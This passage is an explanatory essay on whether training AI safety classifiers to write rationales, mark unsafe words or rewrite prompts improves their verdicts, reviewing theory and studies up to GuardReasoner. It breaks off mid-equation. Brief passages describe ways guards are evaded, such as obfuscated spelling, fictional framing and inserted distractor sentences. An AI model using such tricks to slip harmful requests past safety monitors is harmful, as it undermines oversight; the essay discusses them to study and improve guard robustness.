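# Whether teaching a safety model to explain and rewrite improves its judgments

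## Safety models and the extra outputs they can be trained to give

A safety model, or guard, is a classifier that judges whether messages between a person and an AI assistant are harmful. It is separate from the assistant, and a company may run it on users' messages, the assistant's replies, or both. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), later guards followed the approach of Llama Guard, whose developers had an instruction-following language model classify prompts and replies using a list of risk categories.

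The simplest guards return one word, safe or unsafe, but many now return more. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a benchmark of safety in reasoning models, describes Octopus, a guard from Alibaba that adds a numerical score and an explanation to its label. Other guards point to the offending words or propose a harmless version of the text. Users and auditors may want these extras for their own sake. Machine learning theory gives reasons why training a model to produce them might make its verdicts better or worse.

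Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write one token at a time. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the desired tokens more probable. In label-only training, each example contains only a text and a verdict.

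### One message, four outputs

An assistant might receive the message "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I mix into its food to keep it quiet for good?" The writer may want a calming supplement or poison, and "for good" makes poison seem more likely.

A guard trained on all four kinds of output would first give a verdict, here "unsafe". Its rationale might be that the user wants to give a substance to someone else's animal without the owner's consent, and that "quiet for good" suggests lasting injury or death. Localization means marking the words that make a text unsafe, so the guard would mark "mix into its food" and "quiet for good" but not the words about barking. Its rewrite would remove the harm and keep the complaint: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do to get some quiet?"

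A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If it has only learned to link "mix into its food" with poisoning, it will correctly flag a request to poison a dog, but it will also flag an owner who wants to hide a worming tablet in a dog's dinner. *HaloGuard 1.0* treats such cases, rather than obviously harmful prompts, as the main difficulty of guarding, and says that a guard relying on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also turns away harmless users. To write a rationale or a rewrite, a model has to use more of what the message asks for. These and any other outputs besides the verdict are called auxiliary outputs, and the hope is that the better grasp of the message they require carries over to the verdict.

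Developers obtain these outputs in different ways, which affects what the verdict could gain from them. The guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) has two classifiers on top of one shared encoder, the part of a network that turns text into internal numbers. One classifier labels the prompt and the other labels the words that justify the decision, so both tasks shape the encoder during training. LR-Guard, the model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), writes a label followed by a list of the exact unsafe words. For a safe prompt, that list must contain the fixed phrase "safe prompt", which repeats the label, so only the unsafe examples teach the model anything extra in that format. LLaDA-Guard, from *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), gets its additional outputs without being trained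 on them. Its developers train it to reconstruct a text under each of the two labels, and it picks the label that makes the text more probable. The same calculation also produces marked words and a rewriting procedure, which turned 60.7% of unsafe prompts into safe ones on average. Any strength in LLaDA-Guard's verdicts therefore comes from the reconstruction and is not a benefit of learning to rewrite.

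### Training on rationales and writing them in use

A developer who adds rationales usually changes both the examples the model learns from and what the model writes once it is in use. The developer can make either change without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Used without rationales | Used with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without rationales | Label-only model returns its verdict | Label-only model gives reasons because the prompt tells it to |
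| Trained with rationales | Model has learned from reasons but returns only the verdict | Model writes reasons along with the verdict |

Comparing the cells in the left-hand column shows the effect on the verdict of training on rationales alone, and comparing those in the bottom row shows the effect of writing them out. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one combines the two effects. A developer makes this last comparison when replacing an ordinary guard with one that explains its verdicts.

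Suppose a model trained only on labels scores 80, while a model trained with rationales scores 83 when it gives only a label and 82 when it also writes out its reasons. One team could compare 80 with 82 and correctly report that reasoning helps, while another could compare 83 with 82 and correctly report that it hurts. Each published experiment compares only some of the four combinations of training and output, so results that seem to conflict may come from different comparisons.

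*DT-Guard* (2026) belongs in the bottom left cell because its model trains on explicit reasoning but outputs only structured labels in use. Some newer guards fit the table less neatly because they replace the written rationale with latent reasoning, which is intermediate computation held in the model's internal states. LR-Guard reserves 32 internal positions for this reasoning, with eight for the case that a prompt is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen for weighing the two. Such a guard writes no rationale but computes for longer than a plain classifier, so an advantage over label-only training could come from the rationales it learned from or from the added computation.

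The clearest evidence comes from comparing two models that share their starting weights, data and training schedule and differ only in the outputs they learn to produce. *RealGuard* (2026) comes close to this. It compares its latent-reasoning model with label-only training and with continued training on written rationales, under matched starting points and settings. Continued rationale training scored 0.65, 1.63 and 1.41 points lower than the latent model at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. DT-Guard, with 4 billion parameters, beats several guards with 8 billion. That result is useful to a buyer but is much weaker evidence about rationales, because the models also differ in their data and base models.

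### Why the extra training might help

A verdict carries at most one bit of information about a text, so label-only training gives the model the same target for two messages that are unsafe for unrelated reasons. Rationales distinguish such messages and therefore give richer supervision than labels. For this reason, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) first trains its guard on step-by-step rationales, then compresses them into internal steps, so the finished guard never writes them.

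The classic account of how such supervision affects the main task is Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997). A network that learns several tasks through one shared layer can use, for one task, a feature that it developed for another. Caruana called one form of this eavesdropping, in which the feature is hard to learn from the main task but easy to learn from an extra one. In his example, a network used information available before hospital admission to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying. The records also held 35 laboratory results that doctors would obtain only after admission. Caruana could not use these as inputs, so he trained the network to predict them as extra outputs and ignored those predictions in use, which is the arrangement in the bottom left cell of the table. Errors fell by roughly 6 to 12%, depending on the share of patients the model had to declare low-risk.

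Extra outputs might also help for reasons unrelated to what they teach, such as adding noise to training or changing the effective learning rate. Caruana tested for this by shuffling the extra targets among the training cases, which kept their overall distribution but broke their link to individual cases, and the benefit disappeared. The same check could be used on a safety model. If rationales attached to the wrong prompts helped as much as those attached to the right ones, their content could not be the cause.

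*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) quantifies this idea by treating learning as the elimination of candidate rules, or hypotheses, that disagree with the training examples. With labels alone, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε grows as d/ε, where d measures the size of the set of candidates. When each example also shows the reasoning, the number grows as d/I(ε). To define I(ε), the paper considers every candidate whose verdicts are wrong more than a share ε of the time. Each has some probability of matching the true rule in both reasoning and verdict, and I(ε) is the negative logarithm of the largest such probability. Candidates that agree with the true rule on nearly every verdict may still reason differently from it on most inputs, in which case I(ε) is far larger than ε, so fewer examples are needed.

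Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, and each bad one gives the wrong verdict on 2% of texts, but wrong reasoning or a wrong verdict on 50% of texts. A bad rule has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of matching all of 20 labelled examples, but about a one-in-a-million chance (0.5^20) if the examples also include reasoning. To be 95% sure of discarding every bad rule, the bound requires about 490 labelled examples, or 15 examples with reasoning.

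In this theory, the reasoning can never hurt if some candidate reproduces both the true verdicts and the true reasoning. If no candidate does, Altabaa and colleagues warn, the supervision can be "harmful or distracting". In their extreme case, some candidate fits every verdict but none can fit the reasoning on any input. All candidates then look equally bad in training, so the learner cannot identify the good one, although labels alone would have been enough. Rationales in free prose are far from the case where reasoning cannot hurt, because two competent annotators will defend the same verdict in different words, and a small model may be unable to predict much of that wording.

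*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) finds a similar trade-off using a different approach. It treats an explanation as a restriction on the model's behavior, such as a rule that its output must not depend on a certain part of the input. This is closer to localization than to a written rationale. The paper's bound on the error has two main parts: the error of the best classifier that respects the restriction, and a term that grows with the variety of classifiers still allowed. Explanations reduce the second part, but they raise the first if they are wrong or the developer enforces them too strictly, because the restriction then excludes the good classifiers. The paper expressly includes explanations from a larger "teacher" model, which is how many developers of guards obtain their rationales.

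### What a trusted explanation once guaranteed

The idea that a learner gets more from an example with an explanation predates all of this work. In the 1980s, researchers in explanation-based learning wanted programs that could generalize from a single case. The method in *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) uses a domain theory, a set of rules and facts taken as true, to prove that the case is an instance of the concept being learned.

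In one of their cases, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another from a single example, a red box on a blue end table. Under the domain theory, a lighter object may go on a heavier one, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 units unless something indicates otherwise. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1, and the stack is safe. The program then works back through this proof and keeps only the conditions it depends on. The resulting rule is that any object whose volume times density is below 5 can safely go on an end table. The rule leaves out colour and ownership because the proof did not use them. One example is enough because the proof guarantees the rule, as long as the theory is true.

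A good rationale for the message about the dog should likewise pick out the covert dosing and the permanence as relevant and leave out the dog's breed and the time of night. But no one has a domain theory of harm that can be used to prove verdicts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that for most real tasks the theory is incomplete, inconsistent, or requires too much computation. Even in their end table example, the theory could give the table two different weights, one by default and another from its volume and density. They still thought that a weak theory could guide learning. We can't use economics to prove which shares will double in a year, but it gives us reason to think that a company's cash matters and its president's middle initial does not. A rationale from a capable model can similarly indicate which details matter without proving the verdict.

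DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, showed how a plausible explanation can mislead. A program that knows suitcases are liftable by their handles can "prove" that a small pail with a suitcase handle is a cup. Each step looks sound, but the hand that lifts the pail gets in the way of drinking from it. They also distinguished explanations that a system derives for itself from those it builds by watching someone else solve the problem. In the second case, there is "no guarantee" that the solution or its explanation is the best one, and the system also learns the expert's inefficiencies. A safety model trained on another language model's rationales is likewise learning from someone else's solutions, and those rationales come without a proof. If the teacher model habitually justifies its verdicts by citing alarming words, the student model learns to do the same.

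### Why it might hurt

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. Let V be the loss on the verdict and R the loss on the rationale. With both outputs in training, the model minimizes

L = V + λR

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. Label-only training is the case λ = 0. Any λ above zero means that the model may accept a slightly worse verdict in exchange for a better rationale.

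In the most common recipe, developers put the verdict and the rationale in one string of text and average the loss over all its tokens, which sets the balance between the two without anyone deciding on it. If the verdict takes 1 token and the rationale 200, the verdict is diluted to 1 of 201 terms in the average, or about 0.5%. Its influence on training can be larger than that, because rationale tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little to the updates. Still, the balance depends on how long the teacher's rationales are. Developers can correct for this dilution by weighting each component of the output separately, and it does not arise when the verdict has its own loss.

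The two tasks may also pull the shared parameters in different directions. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Take a model with two parameters, a verdict gradient v = (1, 0) and a rationale gradient r = (−0.5, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is

v·r / (|v||r|) = −0.5 / 1.118 ≈ −0.45

and the negative sign means that they conflict. Their sum is (0.5, 1). For a small step of a given rate, the verdict loss falls by an amount proportional to v·(v + r) = 0.5, compared with 1 for the verdict gradient alone. Progress on the verdict has halved. With r = (−1.5, 1) the same product would be −0.5, and the step would make the verdict worse.

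Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) defined conflict this way in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They expected conflict to do damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, so that the gradient overestimates a step's benefit to the dominant task and underestimates its harm to the other. Conflict alone is not harmful in their view, because the summed gradient is still the right direction for the summed loss. A long rationale could plausibly produce the larger gradient.

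Their remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, v becomes (0.8, 0.4) and r becomes (0, 1), and progress on the verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Later findings cast doubt on both how well this works and how common conflicts are. *Recon* (2023) found that such gradient surgery makes conflicts only slightly rarer during training, and in some cases more frequent. *PiKE* (2025) observed that conflicts are common in vision and in small language models but rare in the training of large language models, where the gradients of different tasks mostly agree or are nearly unrelated. Guards range from under a billion parameters to eight billion or more, so neither finding settles what happens in a particular guard.

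PerceptGuard, a guard for text, images, audio and video, is trained to write rationales but takes its verdict directly from the model's internal state. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) proves that, for this guard, the inner product used to measure conflict between the rationale and verdict gradients also shows when the rationale loss helps. If it is positive and the step is small enough, adding the rationale loss improves the update for the verdict. In a one-parameter example in the same paper, the added loss does harm once the step size exceeds two thirds, even though the gradients agree perfectly.

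PerceptGuard's ablation, which adds the training objectives one at a time, found that training on rationales improved some judgments and worsened others. Every version gives its verdict without writing a rationale. Adding the rationale objective raised the share of harmful requests caught on the paper's own benchmark from 76.24% to 82.18%. On 32 other tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy defined below) rose from 88.60 to 89.01 for requests but fell from 73.39 to 72.56 for replies. The added objective also trained the model to write out its verdict as text, so the gain on requests cannot be attributed to the rationales alone.

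No one can reliably predict from the tasks themselves whether training them together will help. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained vision networks on every combination of five tasks. With a small network, pairs of tasks did 1.15% worse on average than separate networks of half the size. With a larger network they did 13.54% better, though much of that gain came from edge detection. How well a pair did in the small network was almost unrelated to how well it did in the large one (a correlation of 0.08). Similar tasks did not reliably help each other. With only 5% of the data, most tasks did worse when trained with others, contrary to the common assumption that extra tasks help most when data are scarce.

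They also found that learning to predict the orientation of surfaces improved performance on the task it was paired with in 15 of 16 networks, while accuracy at predicting orientation tended to fall. So an auxiliary output can help the main task even when the output itself is poor. Likewise, even if a guard writes excellent rationales, they may not improve its verdicts.

### How to score a verdict

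Say a test set holds 100 unsafe texts and 1,000 safe ones, and a guard flags 80 of the unsafe texts and 50 of the safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe texts caught, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, is 80 out of 130, or 62%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.70

The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts wrongly flagged, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

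F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe texts in the test. If the same guard were tested on 10,000 safe texts and still flagged 5% of them, it would raise 500 false alarms, and its F1 would drop to about 0.24. Most real traffic is harmless, so an operator may care more about recall at a fixed false-positive rate. To measure this, the tester raises the score a text needs to be flagged until the guard flags at most 1% of the safe texts, or 10 out of 1,000. If the guard still flags 55 of the 100 unsafe texts, its recall at 1% false positives is 55%. Another guard with the same F1 could flag only 30 of the unsafe texts at that rate. Rationales may affect F1 and recall at 1% false positives differently, for instance if a guard's scores are so close to 0 and 1 that moving the threshold changes little.

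Recall is almost meaningless without a false-positive rate, since a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%. PerceptGuard's final recall on its own benchmark was 86.06%, compared with 71.50% for the best rival. This comparison is meaningful because both were also run on 550 harmless inputs, of which PerceptGuard flagged 8.55% and the rival 24.00%.

One score is not enough to judge an extra output, because the output can help at one threshold and do nothing, or some harm, at another. Caruana gave his pneumonia network an extra output that predicted survival under a different error measure. Errors fell by 10.8% when the network had to pick out the safest tenth of patients and rose by 1.9% when it had to pick out the safest half, although the rise was small enough to be chance.

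### Robust to what

People who say that explanations make a classifier more robust can mean any of four things, and the message about the dog can illustrate each one.

Robustness to label noise concerns errors in the training data. Annotators may disagree about the dog message, and some training sets will contain it with the wrong verdict. Caruana argued that an extra task can average out such errors, but this holds only if the errors in the two signals are independent. When a teacher model receives a wrong label and writes a rationale to justify it, the label and the rationale contain the same error, so it does not average out.

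A safety model is robust to spurious correlations if it does not rely on features that accompany a label in the training data without justifying it. The phrase "mix into its food" is such a feature if it appears in that data only in examples of poisoning. The language of a message can be another. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a guard may learn to treat a language or script as a sign of attack if its training data use translation mainly to disguise harmful prompts. Marked words and rationales seem best suited to this problem, since they can direct the model to the features that justify the verdict.

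A safety model is robust to altered inputs if it still recognizes a harmful request after the wording has changed, often on purpose. For example, someone might write "qu!et f0r g00d" or wrap the request in a story about a fictional vet. Explaining the original wording does not necessarily help with these changes. PerceptGuard's ablation added an objective that trains the model to name how a request conceals its intent, and recall on adversarially altered requests rose by 13.23% over the version that already had rationales.

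A safety model is robust to new domains if its judgments stay accurate on texts from a different source, or of a different kind, than those in training. An example is the same question in a veterinary forum, where asking what to mix into a dog's food is routine. The main guarantees of Altabaa and colleagues do not cover such texts, because they assume that test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. Only an out-of-domain test can show whether a model has this robustness. LR-Guard's developers, for example, trained versions of it on different collections of prompts and scored them on both familiar data and data from the other sources.

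## Early tests of robustness in classifiers that explain themselves

In 2022, two groups directly tested whether classifiers that explain themselves are also more robust. They used ordinary language tasks and models that are now outdated. The largest had 774 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Their results are still useful because they show that whether explanations help or harm can depend on the amount of training data and the size of the model.

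### Rationales in free text

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, compared models trained on answers alone with models trained to add a written rationale. They used two sizes from each of three language model families (BART, GPT-2 and T5), the smallest with 140 million parameters. One task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise that a couple is playing in the tide with their son contradicts the hypothesis that the family is sitting down to dinner, and the rationale is that they cannot do both at once. The other task was answering multiple-choice questions that need common sense. People had written the rationales for both tasks.

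The models gave the answer first and the rationale second, so the rationale could not change the answer. Any difference in the answers therefore came from training on rationales, not from writing them at the time of answering. However, the two kinds of model were not perfectly matched, because the rationale models saw every training example twice, once with the answer alone and once with the rationale attached. The answer-only copies were included because early trials without them had gone worse.

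Ross and colleagues checked whether the models relied on spurious correlations by testing them on items where those correlations point to the wrong answer. They used two existing challenge sets for the inference task. In HANS, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but may not follow from it. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". In CAD, people have edited the sentences to change the correct answer. Ross and colleagues also made a hard subset of the ordinary test for each task. They found words that appear with one answer in the training data more often than chance would explain, then kept the test items in which those words suggest a wrong answer. For example, "nobody" is associated with contradiction, so a pair that contains it but is not a contradiction counts as hard.

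With 1,000 training examples, rationales helped most of the inference models a little. BART-large gained 1.1 percentage points on the ordinary test, 1.8 on CAD and 2.0 (standard error 0.9) on the hard subset, where it had scored 73.8% without rationales. Its accuracy on HANS stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. T5-large gained almost nothing on the ordinary test, and its score on HANS fell by 1.1 points.

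With more data, up to 100,000 examples, the effect often reversed. Rationales made BART-base and both GPT-2 models worse on the hard subset and widened the gap between their scores on easy and hard items. BART-large did not show this decline. The T5 results were mixed. Rationales lowered scores on HANS at every data size, but from 5,000 examples upward they narrowed the gap between easy and hard items for T5-large.

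The commonsense results were less consistent. Rationales generally helped the large versions of BART and GPT-2 and tended to hurt the others at the full 7,598 examples, but most gains on the hard subset were no bigger than the standard error. Ross and colleagues suspected that there was less to correct in this data, since they had found only 43 suspicious features in it, compared with 3,496 in the inference data.

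Within each model family, rationales usually helped the larger model more, or hurt it less. This did not hold across families, so a large T5 model could gain less or lose more from rationales than a smaller BART model. The effects of rationales on two challenge sets, HANS and CAD, had a correlation of only 0.27, so a developer who tests a guard on one kind of tricky prompt learns little about how it will handle another.

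The content of the rationales mattered too. Shuffling rationales among the training examples mostly made robustness worse than having none. For the commonsense questions, Ross and colleagues compared three kinds of unshuffled rationale. If the question is where to get a dog, a "positive" rationale explains that pet stores sell animals, a "negative" one explains why a park, a rug and the other options are wrong, and a combined one does both. With 1,000 examples, positive rationales raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, negative ones lowered it by 4.1, and combined ones lowered it by 2.3. Shortening the longer rationales did not remove the harm, so length was not the cause. But GPT-2-medium gained from all three kinds, and most from the combined one, so these results do not support a general rule against explaining why the alternatives are wrong.

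### What an explanation has to add

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a possible reason why the benefit fades with more data. They noted that several earlier attempts to train models to produce explanations had not improved accuracy, so they gave the model explanations as input instead. For each new case, their system retrieves explanations that people wrote for earlier cases and passes them to the classifier with the new text.

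They built an artificial task in which they could control what the explanations contained. Each example is a list of 20 integers, and the model must predict whether one number occurs more often than another. The first two integers determine which numbers to compare. If a list begins with 962 and 1, the model must predict whether 80 occurs more often than 40; if it begins with 962 and 2, whether 17 occurs more often than 27. The explanation for either list gives the four numbers assigned to 962: 80, 40, 17, 27.

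With 500 codebook entries and ten examples of each, a model reached about 62% accuracy without explanations and more than 98% with retrieved explanations. Ten times as much training data without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%. But when there were few entries and many examples of each, the model could learn what to count from the examples alone, and explanations were no longer needed. Plentiful data might make rationales redundant in the same way in the experiments of Ross and colleagues. That would explain why a benefit disappears but not why it turns into harm, which is more likely caused by competition between the verdict loss and the rationale loss.

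On three real datasets, including the same inference data, Hase and Bansal found no statistically significant gain. On the full inference data, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. They concluded that explanations must meet six conditions to help. Three concern retrieval. Some simple feature must link a new case to the relevant explanations, and the classifier and the retriever must each be reasonably good before the other is trained. The other three plausibly also apply to guards trained on rationales. An explanation must supply something the model cannot easily infer from the text, it must be relevant to other cases, and the model must be able to learn to interpret it.

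The last condition matters most for spurious correlations. In one version of the artificial task, the two pairs of numbers always gave the same answer in training, and the explanation identified only the pair that mattered. The model still did not learn to prefer that pair. A person would read the explanation as an instruction, but the model received it as two more integers at the end of a list. Hase and Bansal suggested that models would have to learn to interpret explanations from earlier training on large bodies of text, which gives larger models an advantage.

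### Larger models

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested models up to the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They planted false cues in the training data. In one case, every offensive post mentioned a username and no inoffensive post did. In the test data, the cue no longer predicted the answer. Each training set had 1,000 examples. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in percent, with the results for the planted cues averaged.

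| Task | No cue, labels only | No cue, with explanations | Planted cue, labels only | Planted cue, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is more plausible | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Is a claim true | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Does one sentence imply another | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Is a post offensive | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Explanations clearly protected the model on two of the four tasks. On offensive posts, the task closest to a guard model's, they lowered the score by 4 points when the data were clean and raised it by 2.5 when the data contained a planted cue. When that cue was the length of the post, the model scored little better than chance with or without explanations. The planted cues were also unusually strong, since each predicted the label perfectly. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue in the inference task, explanations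 did better than labels alone only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded 0.8.

Larger models still fared better with explanations. When cues were present, explanations added an average of 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.8 for the smallest, which had 2.7 billion parameters. Without a cue, they lowered the largest model's score by 1.8 points and the smallest's by 13.2. The 13-billion-parameter version got 95% of the largest model's gain, so a guard model would not need to be very large to benefit.

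These models wrote the explanation before the answer, both in training and in use, so part of the effect may come from writing the explanation. Every training set had only 1,000 examples, so the experiment does not show whether large models also lose the benefit when data are plentiful.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used more data, 20,000 examples per task, but measured ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to spurious correlations. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 either on answers alone or on answers preceded by rationales from GPT-3.5. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Some of these losses persisted in a 13-billion-parameter model and in models from other developers. Rationales tended to help more on harder tasks.

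When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to the label-only level, so the content of the rationales had lowered it. They also examined 100 cases that the label-only model got right and the rationale model got wrong. In 57 the rationale was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only restated the question. One rationale focused on a computer company's decisions about its conference, and the model filed the story under business instead of technology. A guard could make the same kind of mistake by writing a sensible paragraph about animal care and overlooking "for good".

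Rationales made the models' confidence more trustworthy on 12 of the 18 tasks. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the most common answer's share of the ten as the model's confidence. Rationales can therefore make a safety model less accurate but better at signalling when it is unsure.

Training a model to explain its answers may take very little data. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-large and OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give labels followed by explanations. They tested both on 19 datasets from other sources, including HANS. Models trained on at most 128 examples per class did about as well as models trained on full datasets, one of which had roughly 550,000 examples. Human raters scored OLMo's explanations 0.64 out of 1 when it was trained on 128 examples per class from that dataset, but 0.41 when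 it was trained on all of it. Because every model was trained to explain, the experiment doesn't test whether explaining improves the labels.

### How a rationale can teach a shortcut

The form of an explanation often reveals the label. For example, "Not all babies are blonde" explains why a sentence about a baby does not settle whether the baby is blonde, and its wording alone suggests the label "neutral". Hase and Bansal left out the labels when they retrieved explanations of this kind because a model could easily infer them. In the data on offensive posts, an explanation may begin "This post implies that" if the post is offensive, and otherwise state that the post implies nothing offensive.

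Suppose a guard learns from 1,000 messages, half of them unsafe. The teacher model writes "This message seeks to cause harm" for every unsafe message and "This message is harmless" for every safe one. Any rule that gets the verdict right then also gets the rationale right, so the rationales eliminate no wrong rules beyond those the labels already eliminate. In the terms of Altabaa and colleagues, I(ε) shrinks to about ε, and by the earlier calculation the guard would still need about 490 examples instead of 15.

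Now suppose that the template quotes a phrase. "Mix into its food" occurs in 400 of the 500 unsafe messages, and the teacher explains each of them with "The phrase 'mix into its food' points to poisoning". The phrase also occurs in 20 safe messages from owners who want to hide a tablet in a dog's dinner, and these get the standard sentence about being harmless. To write such rationales, the guard has to learn to detect the phrase. This is Caruana's eavesdropping with the wrong feature. The extra task makes the phrase easy for the guard to use in its verdict, and in training, labelling every message that contains the phrase unsafe is correct for 400 of 420 messages, or 95%. On a veterinary forum where only 2 in 100 messages with the phrase are unsafe, a guard that relies on it would raise 98 false alarms for every 2 unsafe messages it caught. A label-only guard could learn the same shortcut,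 but its training doesn't specifically require it to detect the phrase.

Better rationales would mention the phrase in both kinds of message, then give the detail that distinguishes the two kinds, such as whose dog it is or what the substance does. The 20 safe messages would then be the most instructive in the set.

Wording that reveals the label is not always harmful. The inference explanations have this flaw, yet Ludan and colleagues saw their largest gain on that task. The cues they planted were properties such as sentence length and verb tense, which the explanations had no reason to mention. Explanations may make a model rely less on cues they omit and more on cues they cite. If so, a guard's robustness would depend heavily on which cues its teacher usually cites.

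### Selecting the evidence first

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers made of two networks. The first, the rationalizer, marks each sentence or word with a 1 or a 0. The second, the predictor, receives only the parts marked 1 and uses them to classify the text. By contrast, a model that writes a rationale still reads the whole text when it decides.

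Chen and colleagues then added distracting text to the test inputs without changing the correct answers. If the rationalizer gives the added text a 0 and otherwise selects the same parts as before, the predictor receives the same input and its verdict cannot change. If the rationalizer gives the added text a 1, that text reaches the predictor and may change the verdict. It can also push out real evidence, because the model keeps only a limited share of the input.

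Adding random words or unrelated sentences did little harm to any model, but adding sentences designed to resemble the relevant part of the input did much more. The table shows scores before and after adding such sentences, for models that read everything and for one of the two select-first models Chen and colleagues tested. "With marks" means that the model also learned from evidence people had marked or, in the passage questions, from the sentence containing the answer. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for the passage questions, which use F1.

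| Task | Reads everything | Reads everything, with marks | Selects first | Selects first, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 90.7 → 77.9 | 91.9 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 70.7 → 63.0 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Passage questions | 87.2 → 59.1 | 87.0 → 57.3 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | – | 93.8 → 88.0 | – |
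| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | – | 94.0 → 59.3 | – |

When distracting text was added, the select-first model lost less performance than the model that read everything on four of the five tasks, but the smaller drop makes it look better than it was. On the passage questions, it lost less mainly because it started lower, and it still ended below the other model. It was clearly ahead with the distracting text present only in fact checking and the beer reviews.

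The rationalizer did far worse on the hotel reviews, where the task was to judge cleanliness. When the added sentence contained an adjective about cleanliness, the rationalizer selected that adjective 98.5% of the time, even though the sentence was not about the hotel. The position of the added text also mattered. The select-first model's score on the passage questions fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the added sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

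Training on human marks improved the select-first model on clean text but not under attack. In fact checking, the version trained with marks selected the true evidence more often, but in 77% of cases it selected the sentence added by the attack too. It selected the evidence without the added sentence in only 11% of cases, compared with 32% for the version trained without marks. The marks teach a model what relevant evidence looks like, but the added sentences were designed to look relevant, and none of the marked examples included one to reject.

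Chen and colleagues supplied such decoys with a method they called augmented rationale training. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the rationalizer for selecting them. On fact checking, this reduced the select-first model with human marks' loss of accuracy under attack from 8.8 to 3.9 points, the largest improvement they found. The share of cases in which the model selected the evidence and not the attack text rose from 11% to 64%. Training with unrelated sentences thus helped the model ignore even text written to fit the passage.

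For guards that mark unsafe words, the closest comparison is the model that reads everything and also learns from human marks. It has one shared encoder with separate outputs for the answer and the marks, much like the guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Learning to mark evidence did not make it consistently more robust than the model trained on answers alone. Under attack, it scored 0.8 points lower in fact checking, 1.0 higher on the yes-or-no questions and 1.8 lower on the passage questions. Augmented training reduced the points it lost in fact checking only from 14.8 to 13.1. The model reads the added sentence before it answers, even when it leaves that sentence unmarked.

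## GuardReasoner and the experiment that removed its reasoning

In January 2025, researchers mostly at the National University of Singapore released GuardReasoner and its training data. GuardReasoner is a guard that writes out its reasoning before every verdict. In June 2026, Dongbin Na trained models on the same data with and without the reasoning, and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Both studies used more than 100,000 examples. Ross and colleagues had seen the benefit of rationales fade or reverse with about that many examples in ordinary language tasks.

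### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

The guard model in *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reads a user's prompt and an assistant's reply, then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request.

The training examples came from four public collections: WildGuard (86,759 examples), BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxicChat. These had labels but no reasons, so Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each conversation with its correct labels and asked it to write the steps leading to them. GPT-4o therefore wrote every rationale to support a verdict it had been given. This produced 127,544 examples with an average of 3.6 steps each.

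The next stage was fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues started from three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them to write the rationale followed by the verdict. If X is the conversation, R the rationale and Y the verdict, the loss is

−log P(R, Y | X) = −log P(R | X) − log P(Y | X, R)

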